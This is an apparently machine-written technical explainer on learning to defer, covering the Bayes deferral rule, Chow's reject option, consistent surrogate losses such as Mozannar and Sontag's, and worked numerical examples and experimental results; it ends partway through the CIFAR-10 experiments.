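# Learning to Defer: Training Classifiers to Hand Cases to Human Experts

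## The deferral problem and the best possible rule

Learning to defer is the part of machine learning that trains a system either to predict the answer in each case or to hand the decision to an expert. The expert is usually a person but can be another model, and either may be wrong. The aim is for the model and expert together to make as few errors as possible. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give content moderation as a current application. Online platforms work in roughly this way when software filters the posts that are easy to judge and human moderators read the rest.

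*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a chest X-ray that may or may not show pneumonia. Either a model or a radiologist makes the diagnosis, but not both, and something has to decide which one does so for each patient. More commonly, the model offers a second opinion and the doctor makes the final decision. But earlier experiments had found that people rely too heavily on such opinions when the model is wrong, and that the pair rarely does better than the person or the model alone. Mozannar and colleagues give these findings as their reason for dividing cases between the model and the doctor.

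### The parts of the problem

The input x is the data given to the model, here the pixels of the X-ray. The label y is the true answer, one of K possibilities. The classifier h maps x to a label, and the expert gives an answer m for the same case. The deferral rule r maps x to 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. Many papers call this rule the rejector, or the router when there are several experts. Training changes the classifier and the deferral rule but not the expert. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe the human expert as an already trained black box that may be inconsistent.

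The training data consist of triples (x, y, m): an input, its true label and the expert's answer. In radiology, both y and m may come from radiologists, so Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking y from the consensus of three or more readers and m from a single reader who had no part in that consensus. If the same person supplied both, the expert would always count as right and the system would learn to defer everything. Triples are also expensive to collect, since each needs both a trustworthy label and an expert's answer. A single triple shows only whether the expert was right on that one case, so the system has to infer how often the expert would be right on similar cases.

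The expert may have information, usually written z, that the model lacks. A radiologist may know the patient's history or the results of further tests, while the model has only the image. The training data does not include z, and the deferral rule cannot use it, because the rule has to act before anyone consults the expert. The rule can only learn which kinds of image the expert tends to get right. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a radiologist with this kind of advantage. In one version, the simulated radiologist was always right on X-rays that showed support devices and right 70% of the time on the others. They reasoned that a patient with such devices probably has a medical history that the doctor knows.

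### The system loss

The system loss charges one unit for a wrong answer, whoever gave it, and adds a cost c each time the system asks the expert. With 1[...] standing for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, the loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + (1[m ≠ y] + c) · 1[r(x) = 1] ]

where E is the average over all the cases the system might meet, including the variation in the expert's answers. The first term counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps, the second the expert's errors on the cases it receives, plus the price of asking. The classifier's errors on deferred cases cost nothing. A classifier that is hopeless on one group of patients does no harm if the deferral rule sends that whole group to someone who reads them well.

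The unit of c is errors, so at c = 0.10, ten consultations count as much as one wrong diagnosis. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues note in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that c can represent money when the expert is a person and computation when it is a larger model. Ruggieri and Pugnana point out that c applies whether or not the expert's answer is right. It can also vary from case to case without changing anything essential below. A hospital that finds it hard to put a price on a radiologist's time may prefer to cap the share of cases it defers, which Mozannar and colleagues write as a constraint on the probability that r(x) = 1.

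### The best rule, one input at a time

The class probability η_y(x) is the probability that the label is y given the input x, and the expert accuracy Acc(x) is the probability that the expert's answer is right given x. Assuming both are known, Mozannar and Sontag derive the best possible rule from them in a short argument.

The system loss is an average over inputs. If the classifier and the deferral rule may be any functions at all, the choice made at one input places no restriction on the choice at another, so the average is smallest when the expected loss is smallest at every x separately. Fix one x, then. If the classifier answers with label k, it is wrong with probability 1 − η_k(x). Its best choice is the most probable label, with expected loss 1 − max η_y(x), where the maximum runs over the labels. If the expert answers, the expected loss is 1 − Acc(x) + c. Deferring is at least as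 good when

1 − Acc(x) + c ≤ 1 − max η_y(x)

and rearranging gives the Bayes rule for deferral:

defer when Acc(x) − c ≥ max η_y(x).

When the two sides are equal, either choice is optimal. Mozannar and Sontag give ties to the expert, while Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues give them to the classifier in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026).

In practice, the classifier is often worse than the best possible one, or it is already trained and won't be retrained. The same argument holds if we replace max η_y(x) with the probability that this particular classifier is right at x. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves this version for one model deferring to another, where the best rule is to defer when doing so raises the probability of a correct answer by more than c. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*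 (2026) describes the corresponding rule for a fixed classifier under more general losses.

The rule also shows when an expert can help. Suppose the radiologist sees only the image and has no other information relevant to the diagnosis. Given the image, the radiologist's answer then carries no further information about the label, and the chance that it is right is an average of the class probabilities, weighted by how often the radiologist gives each answer. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so Acc(x) cannot exceed max η_y(x), and deferring would never improve on a perfect classifier. Mozannar and Sontag make the same observation about their own chest X-ray experiments, where the reference labels were readings of the image alone, so a rich enough model with enough data would not have needed an expert. Deferral therefore helps only if the expert has information that is not in x,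 or if the classifier lacks the data or capacity to extract everything that is. More training data can improve the classifier's use of x, but it cannot replace information that only the expert has.

### Four cases

The table applies the rule to four inputs. The problem has at least three possible labels, because with only two, the more probable label would always have a probability of at least 0.50.

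| Model's probability of being right | Expert accuracy | Cost c | Expected loss if the model answers | Expected loss if the expert answers | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Predict |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Defer |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Predict |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Predict |

If the model has a 0.90 chance of being correct and the expert has a 0.95 chance, the expert is more accurate, but a five-point gain does not justify a ten-point penalty for consulting them. If the chances are 0.40 and 0.35, the model is probably wrong, and a system that defers whenever its confidence drops below one half would pass the case to an expert who is even more likely to be wrong.

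Another rule is to defer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This is the right rule for the older reject option, under which a system may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. In deferral, using it amounts to assuming that Acc(x) − c is the same everywhere. The model's confidence is 0.60 in both of the first two rows, so every threshold treats them alike, although the model should predict in one and defer in the other. If the four cases were equally common, the average loss would be 0.325 for the Bayes rule, 0.375 for the model alone and 0.3625 for the expert alone. The best threshold would defer every case except the one with 0.90 confidence, giving a loss of 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 would give 0.3875, which is worse than never deferring.

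Some deferral mistakes are more serious than others. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that a wrong choice increases the expected loss in proportion to the difference between the two error probabilities, adjusted for any penalty for deferring. Keeping the second case adds 0.20 to the expected loss, whereas deferring the first adds only 0.05. A deferral rule can therefore get many close calls wrong and lose little, provided it gets the cases with large differences right.

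The rule assumes that the probabilities are known, but a real system has only estimates of them. A model is calibrated when its estimated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where its estimate is 0.80. Deferral needs calibrated estimates of both the classifier's accuracy and the expert's. If the classifier's estimate for the second case is 0.85 when its true chance of being right is 0.60, the system will keep that case and miss the largest gain in the table. Calibration is not enough, however, because the estimates must also reflect how the expert's accuracy varies from one kind of case to the next. If the first two cases are equally common and the system cannot tell them apart, it may estimate expert accuracy at 0.675 for both. That estimate is calibrated because it equals the expert's average accuracy over the two cases, but it leads the rule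 to defer both, when it should keep the first.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

A classifier and deferral rule are hard to train by directly minimizing the system loss on the training triples, without estimating the probabilities, because this loss is a count. Models of this kind learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. With 1,000 triples and c = 0, a small change usually alters no prediction or deferral, so the loss stays the same. Occasionally one case switches between right and wrong, and the loss jumps by 0.001. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

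Replacing gradient-based training with another search method does not remove the problem. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest version, with two labels and with a classifier and a deferral rule that each draw one flat boundary through the input space. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a pair with error below one half by any fixed margin, however small, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not. In ordinary classification, by contrast, when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

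The standard solution is to train on a surrogate loss, a smooth loss that training minimises in place of the original one. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, say that a surrogate should be easy to optimise and that its minimiser should be close to that of the original loss. Ordinary classifiers already learn this way, usually with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.60 to 0.61 leaves the number of errors unchanged but lowers the cross-entropy from 0.511 to 0.494, which gives the optimiser a direction to follow. Many surrogates are also convex, or bowl-shaped, in the scores that the model assigns, so any local minimum in those scores is a global minimum.

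A surrogate loss that is easy to minimise might still lead to the wrong decisions unless it is consistent, meaning that minimising its expected value over all possible functions yields the Bayes rule. On the four cases above, the minimiser of a consistent surrogate would defer the second and keep the other three, even without being given the probabilities. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines a surrogate as consistent if, whenever a sequence of models brings the surrogate loss towards its lowest possible value, the loss of their decisions approaches that of the Bayes rule.

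Some results also bound how far the system loss can be from its minimum when the surrogate is close to its own. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, study a related system that learns all T of its classifiers along with the rule for choosing among them. With their surrogate and K labels, the system loss exceeds its minimum by at most T(K − 1) times the amount by which the surrogate exceeds its own. For two classifiers and two labels, a surrogate within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees a system loss within 0.02 of its minimum. Liu and colleagues call this a calibration bound, but the term is unrelated to whether stated probabilities match frequencies.

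Consistency guarantees apply under ideal conditions. They concern the expected surrogate loss, which can be known exactly only with unlimited data, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) claims that its classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier only in the large-sample limit. They also assume that the loss is minimised over all functions, whereas a real model belongs to a limited family that may not contain the Bayes rule. Mozannar and Sontag concede that consistency may then guarantee little. They cite a result showing that if even the best linear classifier makes some errors, one trained with a convex surrogate can have an arbitrarily high error rate. Montreuil and colleagues stress that consistency determines what a surrogate learns at the optimum but not how the loss distributes its training signal across examples during training,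 so two consistent losses can produce systems of quite different quality from the same triples and the same network.

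## From refusing to answer to choosing between machine and person, 1957 to 2019

Learning to defer grew out of the reject option, which lets a classifier refuse to classify a case for a fixed penalty. C. K. Chow introduced the idea in a 1957 paper on character recognition and developed its theory in 1970. His theory does not account for who handles the refused characters or how well they do it. Later researchers trained a separate function to decide when to refuse, and then replaced the fixed penalty with one based on an actual expert's errors.

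### Chow's rule

A wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c. Since the most probable label is wrong with probability 1 − max η_y(x), the system should answer only when

max η_y(x) ≥ 1 − c.

Under Chow's rule, c is the penalty for refusing to answer, as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer. At c = 0.10, the system answers only if its most probable label is at least 90% likely to be correct. At c = 0, it can refuse every case without penalty. With two labels, refusing stops being worthwhile once c reaches 0.50, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

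*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also related the error rate to the refusal rate. If lowering c slightly from 0.20 makes the system refuse another 1% of all cases, each with an error probability of about 0.20, the share of all cases that the system gets wrong falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such changes from c = 0, where the system refuses everything and makes no errors, gives the error rate at any other c without true labels.

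*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the plug-in rule, which is Chow's rule with a model's estimates in place of the exact class probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates contain errors. They proposed using a separate threshold for each class and reported that this gave better results on remote-sensing images.

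### A separate function for refusing

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, argued that thresholds can be too restrictive. In their setting, a classifier h produces a score whose sign predicts one of two labels, −1 or +1. The usual method treats the size of the score as confidence and refuses to answer when it is below a threshold. This works for the best possible classifier, whose score can be the probability of +1 minus one half. But a classifier from a limited family, such as straight lines, may produce large scores for inputs where it is often wrong.

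Their example uses points on a line. Suppose the best boundary between the two labels is at 5, but the labels to the left of 3 are too mixed to predict, so the system should refuse every point there. A threshold on the distance from the boundary can only refuse a symmetric band around 5. A band wide enough to include a point at 1 also includes every point up to 9, most of which the classifier gets right.

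Cortes and colleagues therefore trained a second function, r, alongside the classifier. In their notation the system answers when r(x) is positive and refuses otherwise, and the loss to minimise is

L(h, r) = E[ 1[y·h(x) ≤ 0] · 1[r(x) > 0] + c · 1[r(x) ≤ 0] ].

This is the system loss of the previous section with the expert's errors removed, leaving only the price. One of their surrogates is

max( 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 ).

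The first term is large when r favours answering a case that the classifier gets wrong, and the second is large when r favours refusing. The surrogate is convex, and Cortes and colleagues proved that its minimiser makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. They also bounded how much imperfect minimisation of the surrogate can raise the true loss. At c = 0.25, the true loss exceeds its minimum by at most 8/3 times the amount by which the surrogate exceeds its own minimum.

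They compared the method with an established threshold method on seven public datasets. At c = 0.25, the new method had a lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. To check that the improvement did not come merely from refusing a different number of cases, they adjusted the older method's threshold until both refused the same share, about 5% on skin. The older method then got 13.5% of the remaining cases wrong and the new one 3.0%. The exception was the liver dataset, where the new method refused 98% of cases and had a loss of 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 it would get by refusing every case.

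### The difficulty with more than two labels

The obvious extension to many labels gives each label its own score and keeps r separate. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, found that natural surrogates of this kind are not consistent. Chow's rule depends only on the largest class probability, so the r that minimises the surrogate must change sign exactly where that probability equals 1 − c, however the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. With two labels, there is only one other label, so the problem does not arise.

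With three labels and c = 0.20, the class probabilities (0.80, 0.20, 0) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) both lie on the boundary between answering and refusing. The surrogates that Ni and colleagues studied contain two constants, α and β, which set how strongly the classification term and the refusal term respond to r. In the exponential version, the first set of probabilities requires β/α = 4 and the second requires about 6.66, so no single ratio is right for both. With a ratio of 4, the system refuses some cases that it should answer, and with a ratio of 6.66, it answers some that it should refuse.

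Ni and colleagues tested a logistic version on simulated data with eight classes, choosing the constants so that it would refuse either too rarely or too often. At c = 0.40, the first choice refused nothing and the second refused 28.8% of cases. A plain classifier with Chow's threshold refused 17.3% and came closer to the best possible loss. At c = 0.20, however, the choice that should have refused too often refused 23.2%, fewer than the plain classifier's 28.3%. On yeast, a real dataset with ten classes, both of their surrogates with a separate r led the system to refuse every test case, even at c = 0.40.

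The threshold method did better in theory too. Ni and colleagues proved that training a classifier with cross-entropy and applying Chow's rule to its estimated probabilities is consistent for any number of labels. The method also needs no retraining when the refusal cost c changes. With a fixed refusal cost and more than two labels, a separate r therefore seemed to offer little.

Mozannar and Sontag later described this work as a proof that the 2016 construction could not be consistent for many labels, but Ni and colleagues had explicitly left open whether another surrogate might succeed. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) found three that do in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*. One replaces the exponential classification loss with 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true label. The lowest expected value of this loss is 1 − max η_y(x), which depends only on the largest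 probability and is therefore 0.20 for both sets of probabilities above. Mao and colleagues concede that this loss is hard to optimise and that the other two also have practical drawbacks.

### Replacing the fixed price with an expert

A patient whose X-ray the software refuses still needs a diagnosis, and the doctor who makes it will find some images easier than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, brought this person into the training objective and named the approach learning to defer. Their problem has two labels, 0 and 1. For case i, the model gives probability p_i that the label is 1, the expert gives q_i, and s_i is 1 if the system passes the case to the expert and 0 if it does not. With ℓ as cross-entropy, the loss is

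L_defer = Σ_i [ (1 − s_i)·ℓ(y_i, p_i) + s_i·ℓ(y_i, q_i) ].

This is the negative log-likelihood of a mixture in which either the model or the expert supplies the probability for each case. It resembles an older design called a mixture of experts, where a gating network learns which of several models to use, but here training can change the model and not the expert.

To make the choice trainable by gradient descent, Madras and colleagues replaced s_i with a probability of deferral, π_i. A neural network computes π_i from the input and the model's prediction, and the expected loss on the case becomes

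(1 − π_i)·ℓ(y_i, p_i) + π_i·ℓ(y_i, q_i).

Training raises π_i when the model's loss on a case is higher than the expert's, for example 0.9 against 0.2, and lowers it when the expert's loss is higher, since either change reduces the total loss. The model's loss has weight 1 − π_i, so the model learns mostly from cases it is likely to keep. During training, s_i is drawn at random with probability π_i, using a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through the draw. The finished system defers when π_i is above 0.5.

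They also tried a simpler version that sets two thresholds on an existing model's score and defers when the score falls between them. This version has the same weakness as any other confidence threshold.

Their theorem says that rejection is deferral to an expert whose loss is constant. Add a charge γ for each deferral and suppose that the expert's loss is the same number a on every case. Then

Σ_i [ (1 − s_i)·ℓ(y_i, p_i) + s_i·ℓ(y_i, q_i) + s_i·γ ]

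= Σ_i [ (1 − s_i)·ℓ(y_i, p_i) + s_i·(a + γ) ],

and the second line is the objective for refusing at a fixed price of a + γ. For an expert who is never wrong, a is zero, so Chow's c can be read as the price of consulting a perfect expert.

Mozannar and Sontag later objected that the mixture loss is not consistent and needs an estimate of the expert's uncertainty. Doctors usually give a diagnosis without a probability, and if that diagnosis is treated as certain, the cross-entropy is infinite whenever it is wrong. Stated probabilities do not solve the problem if the expert is overconfident. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and assigns its answers a probability of 0.80, for an expected cross-entropy of 0.50. An expert who is right 90% of the time but always claims 99.9% certainty has an expected cross-entropy of 0.69. The mixture loss is therefore lower when the model handles such cases,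 although deferring them would halve the errors.

### Three simulated experts

Madras and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend (3,309 test cases). Heritage Health contains patient records, and the task is to predict who scores above zero on the Charlson Index, a measure of how many serious conditions someone has (20,044 test cases). Real expert decisions were hard to obtain, so the researchers simulated the expert with a second neural network that received information the model lacked. In Heritage Health, this was the patient's main group of conditions. In COMPAS, it was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals the correct answer for everyone who had. The simulated expert's error rate was 24% on COMPAS and 16% on Heritage Health, compared with 29% and 21% for the model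 alone.

They measured unfairness by averaging the differences between two groups in false positive rate and false negative rate. The groups were black and non-black defendants in COMPAS, and patients over and under 70 in Heritage Health. Adding a multiple of this measure to the loss let them trade accuracy against fairness. They reported the results as curves over many settings of this multiple and of the penalty for deferring, so the results show which method did better but don't give a single number for how much better.

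With the accurate expert, deferral gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than refusal with a fixed penalty. Most of the gain came from fairness, since the expert was already accurate but had not been trained to treat the groups alike. For the biased expert, the second network was trained to increase the difference between groups. The deferral system then passed on fewer cases, often below 20%, and deferred at different rates for the two groups. A system trained with a fixed penalty for refusing did neither, because its loss does not include any information about the expert.

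The experiment with an inconsistent expert was the clearest test of whether the system could choose between model and expert case by case. Madras and colleagues reversed 30% of the expert's answers for defendants below the average age in COMPAS and for men in Heritage Health, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. On COMPAS, the deferral system was more accurate at every rate of deferral than the system with a fixed penalty for deferring, and its best versions were more accurate than either the expert or the model alone. Accuracy kept improving until the system had deferred about 40% of cases. On both datasets, it deferred more cases from the group on which the expert was reliable and fewer from the other group. The most accurate versions also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup, so the overall improvement did not lower accuracy for that subgroup.

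These experiments show that the method can find an expert's weakness when that weakness depends on a visible attribute such as age or sex. A real doctor's mistakes may depend on features that are harder to detect or are missing from the model's input.

### Comparing two estimates of error

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used real doctors' judgments and a simpler procedure. The task was to decide from photographs of the retina whether a patient with diabetes needed to see a specialist. They first trained a classifier without regard to the doctors' strengths. They then trained two small networks on its internal representation of each image, one to predict whether the classifier would be wrong and the other to predict whether the doctors would be. Each image's score is the second estimate minus the first. The images with the highest scores, where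 the doctors seem most likely to do worse than the classifier, go to the classifier, and the rest go to the doctors.

If both estimates are exact and asking a doctor costs nothing, the Bayes rule for deferral is to automate every image with a positive score. Raghu and colleagues instead tried automating different shares of the images and chose the share that worked best. They had a fixed number of doctors' readings, so automating half the images would allow two readings of each remaining one.

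The doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, the classifier alone about 4%, and the combination about 3.5%. On about 5% of the images, the doctors were less likely to err than the classifier. Some of the improvement came from giving the remaining images more readings, so the 3.5% does not measure the effect of choosing between the classifier and a single doctor.

The scores also identified images that the classifier could safely handle without a doctor. Ranking the images by the difference between the two estimates picked out a group, 44% of the total, on which the classifier made no errors, compared with 35% when ranking by the classifier's uncertainty alone. This advantage did not hold on a second dataset with noisier labels, where two early mistakes in one of three training runs cut the average error-free share from 24% to 10%.

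The estimate of the doctors' error was a weak point because the network learned to predict whether doctors would disagree, not whether they would be wrong. An image on which they all made the same mistake would count as easy. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the true difference in error rates, the combination did much better than with the estimates. They concluded that predicting who will be wrong might be worth more than further small improvements to the diagnosis.

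Mozannar and Sontag accept that comparing the two estimates is consistent, but object that the classifier cannot adapt to the expert, which matters when the classifier's capacity is limited. Madras and colleagues trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, but without a guarantee that the result would approach the Bayes rule. The proof by Cortes and colleagues covered joint training, but only for two labels and a fixed penalty for refusing to answer. At the end of 2019, the field still lacked a loss for more than two labels that could train both together from an expert's answers and provably lead to the Bayes rule.

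## The first consistent loss for many classes, 2020

Mozannar and Sontag presented such a loss at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. They treated deferral as an extra class, so a network for K labels has K + 1 outputs. The extra output, written ⊥, stands for handing the case to the expert. The network gives each output a score g, and the system predicts the label with the highest score, or defers if ⊥ scores highest. The classifier and the deferral rule share these scores, and a single optimisation trains both. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls this the single-stage scenario, as opposed to fixing the classifier first and adding the deferral rule later.

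Ordinary cross-entropy cannot train this network because no example has the label ⊥. An X-ray comes with a diagnosis and a radiologist's answer. If the radiologist was right, predicting the diagnosis and deferring are equally good, and the loss has to reward both.

### From deferral to costs

In cost-sensitive classification, each example has a separate cost for every action, and the aim is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Mozannar and Sontag framed deferral this way. They set C_i, the cost of predicting label i, to the classifier's loss for that prediction, and C_⊥, the cost of deferring, to the loss from the expert's answer. A training triple (x, y, m) determines all K + 1 costs. With three labels, label 1 as the truth and no added cost for consulting the expert, the costs of the three labels and of deferring are (0, 1, 1, 0) if the expert was right and (0, 1, 1, 1) if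 not.

Their surrogate for any such problem is

L = − Σ_i (C_max − C_i) · log p_i

where C_max is the largest cost on that example and p_i is the softmax output for action i, exp(g_i) divided by the sum of exp(g_j) over all K + 1 actions. The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. Each action's weight is the amount it saves compared with the worst action. The weights are never negative, and since −log p_i is convex in the scores, the whole loss is too.

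For a fixed input x, let W_i be the average of C_max − C_i over the labels and expert answers that could accompany x. The expected loss is −Σ W_i · log p_i, which is smallest when each p_i is proportional to W_i. The average of C_max is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest expected cost has the largest W_i and therefore the largest p_i, which makes the loss consistent.

The argument also works for consistent losses other than cross-entropy. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) shows that keeping the same weights and replacing −log p_i with any consistent loss for ordinary multiclass classification still gives a consistent loss for deferral.

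### The loss when only errors count

If the only cost is a wrong answer, the costs (0, 1, 1, 0) become the weights (1, 0, 0, 1), and (0, 1, 1, 1) become (1, 0, 0, 0). The general loss then reduces to

L_CE = − log p_y − 1[m = y] · log p_⊥.

The loss is cross-entropy on the true label plus, when the expert is right, cross-entropy on "defer". It depends on whether the expert was right, but not on which wrong answer the expert gave.

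Suppose there are three labels plus the deferral option ⊥, and all four outputs are 0.25. On an example the expert got wrong, a gradient step raises the true label's score by an amount proportional to 0.75 and lowers each of the other three scores, including ⊥'s, in proportion to 0.25. On an example the expert got right, the step raises the scores of both the true label and ⊥ in proportion to 0.50 and lowers those of the two wrong labels by the same amount. Every example therefore trains the classifier, and the expert's correct answers also train the system to defer.

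For a given input, the true label is y with probability η_y(x) and the expert is right with probability Acc(x), so the expected loss is

− Σ_y η_y(x) · log p_y − Acc(x) · log p_⊥.

The class probabilities sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to 1 + Acc(x). The derivative with respect to the score g_y is (1 + Acc(x)) · p_y − η_y(x), and the derivative for ⊥ has the same form with Acc(x) in place of η_y(x). Setting them to zero gives

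p_y = η_y(x) / (1 + Acc(x)) and p_⊥ = Acc(x) / (1 + Acc(x)).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so the highest-scoring label is the most probable one. ⊥ scores at least as high as that label when Acc(x) ≥ max η_y(x), which is the Bayes rule for deferral with c = 0.

If the class probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the expert's accuracy is 0.8, then among 100 such cases the three labels occur 60, 30 and 10 times, and the expert is right 80 times. Dividing each count by their total of 180 gives outputs of 0.333, 0.167, 0.056 and 0.444. The last output is the largest, so the system defers. With an expert accuracy of 0.5, the total is 150 and the outputs are 0.400, 0.200, 0.067 and 0.333, so the system predicts label 1.

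At the optimum, p_⊥ cannot exceed one half, because Acc(x) is at most 1. The softmax does not enforce that limit during training, which is why Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found estimates of expert accuracy above 100%.

Mozannar and Sontag also proved that the surrogate, with logarithms in base 2, is never smaller than the system loss. Whenever the system predicts a wrong label or defers, some other action scores at least as high as the true label, so p_y is at most one half. The surrogate is then at least 1, which is the most that one case can add to the system loss. The surrogate can still be much larger than the system loss. When the expert is right, it is at least 2 even if the system correctly defers, and it equals 2 only when p_y and p_⊥ are both one half. As Mozannar and colleagues later pointed out, the surrogate thus penalises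 the system for not fitting the label of a case that it defers.

### Fixed fees and the older reject option

The same construction settled the question that Ni and colleagues had left open in 2019. In the reject option, deferring always incurs a fixed penalty c, so for c of at most 1 the deferral term has weight 1 − c and the loss is −log p_y − (1 − c) · log p_⊥. At the minimum, the system refuses when 1 − c is at least the largest class probability, which agrees with Chow's rule. Unlike the earlier surrogates, this loss handles both examples from the previous section correctly. With c = 0.20, the class probabilities (0.80, 0.20, 0) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) both give 0.444 for the top label and the same for refusing, so both cases lie exactly on the boundary.

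The weights change slightly when the expert can be wrong and also charges a fee c. If the expert errs, deferring has a loss of 1 + c and is the worst action, so the true label has weight 1 + c, each wrong label has weight c, and ⊥ has weight 0. If the expert is right, the true label has weight 1 and ⊥ has weight 1 − c. Averaged over cases, label y has weight η_y(x) + c(1 − Acc(x)) and ⊥ has weight (1 − c)Acc(x), so the system defers when Acc(x) − c ≥ max η_y(x), as it should. In the example with expert accuracy 0.8, a fee of 0.10 gives the top label a weight of 0.62 and ⊥ a weight of 0.72, so the system still defers. With a fee of 0.25, the weights are 0.65 and 0.60, and the system predicts the label itself.

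*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) rescales the costs so that the cost of deferring is at most 1. A wrong label is then always among the worst actions, so it has no weight in the loss.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) credit Mozannar and Sontag with the first surrogate loss for learning to defer that leads to the Bayes rule. Using it required only one extra output unit, a different loss function and a record of whether the expert was right on each training example.

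### The weight α

Mozannar and Sontag added an adjustable weight to the loss:

L_α = − (α · 1[m = y] + 1[m ≠ y]) · log p_y − 1[m = y] · log p_⊥.

α multiplies the term for the true label when the expert is right and has no effect when the expert is wrong. At α = 1, this is the original loss. A value below 1 shifts the classifier's training toward cases that the expert gets wrong, and at α = 0 the cases that the expert gets right train the system only to defer. A value above 1 discourages deferral.

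The consistency proof covers only α = 1. Mozannar and Sontag state that the loss is not consistent for any other value, as do Verma and Nalisnick. Suppose again that the expert is right half the time, whichever label is true. Label 1 occurs in 60 of 100 cases, and the expert is right on 30 of them. With α = 0.5, those 30 count as 15, so label 1 has a total weight of 45, against 50 for deferral. The system defers all 100 cases and makes 50 errors, where predicting label 1 would have made 40. With α = 2 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, label 1 has a weight of 108 against 80 for deferral, so the system instead keeps cases that it should hand over.

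Mozannar and Sontag treated α as a setting to tune. They suggested training on about 80% of the data with α = 1, or with plain cross-entropy, and then fine-tuning on the rest with each of several values of α between 0 and 10. The user then chooses α, and a threshold for how far the score for ⊥ must exceed that of the best label before the system defers, to get the best combined accuracy of model and expert on separate validation data. The threshold can correct some of the bias that α introduces, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

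An inconsistent setting of α can still work better for a limited model. In 200 simulated problems with two groups of cases, one of which the expert handled well, a linear model with α = 0 beat separately trained models by an average of 6.39 percentage points. With α = 0.5 or 1, it only matched them.

### Image experiments

Mozannar and Sontag simulated every expert in their experiments, though in one case they drew the answers from labels given by real people. Their main baseline was Raghu and colleagues' method, which compares confidence in the classifier with confidence in the expert. The accuracy figures below include no penalty for deferring, however often a method deferred.

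CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and horses. The simulated expert was always right on the first k classes and guessed at random on the others. The researchers weakened the classifier by using a smaller network and leaving out data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of images. On its own, the classifier was right on 90.47% of test images, although a network of this type could reach 96.2%.

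They also tried two other methods. One trained a network to recognise images from the first k classes and deferred on those. The other was their own multiclass version of the mixture loss from Madras and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of the model and expert together, in percent.

| Classes the expert knows (k) | New loss, α = 0.5 | New loss, α = 1 | Comparing confidences | Recognising the expert's classes | Mixture loss |
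|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.92 | 90.41 | 90.47 | 89.54 | 90.40 |
| 3 | 91.94 | 91.47 | 90.71 | 89.48 | 90.40 |
| 5 | 93.66 | 93.40 | 92.52 | 90.64 | 90.40 |
| 7 | 97.11 | 96.49 | 95.50 | 95.28 | 90.40 |
| 9 | 99.00 | 97.70 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 95.09 |

Across all ten values of k, the new loss beat the comparison of confidences by an average of about 1.0 percentage point with α = 0.5, but by only 0.45 points with α = 1, the version the proof covers. With α = 1, it was slightly worse at k = 1, 8 and 9. The accuracies have no error ranges, so the smallest differences may be noise. The results were better with α = 0.5 because its bias towards deferral did little harm. This expert was perfect on some classes, so deferring those images could never be a mistake. At k = 5, the expert was right on 93.7% of the images deferred with α = 0.5 and on 88.8% of those deferred with α = 1.

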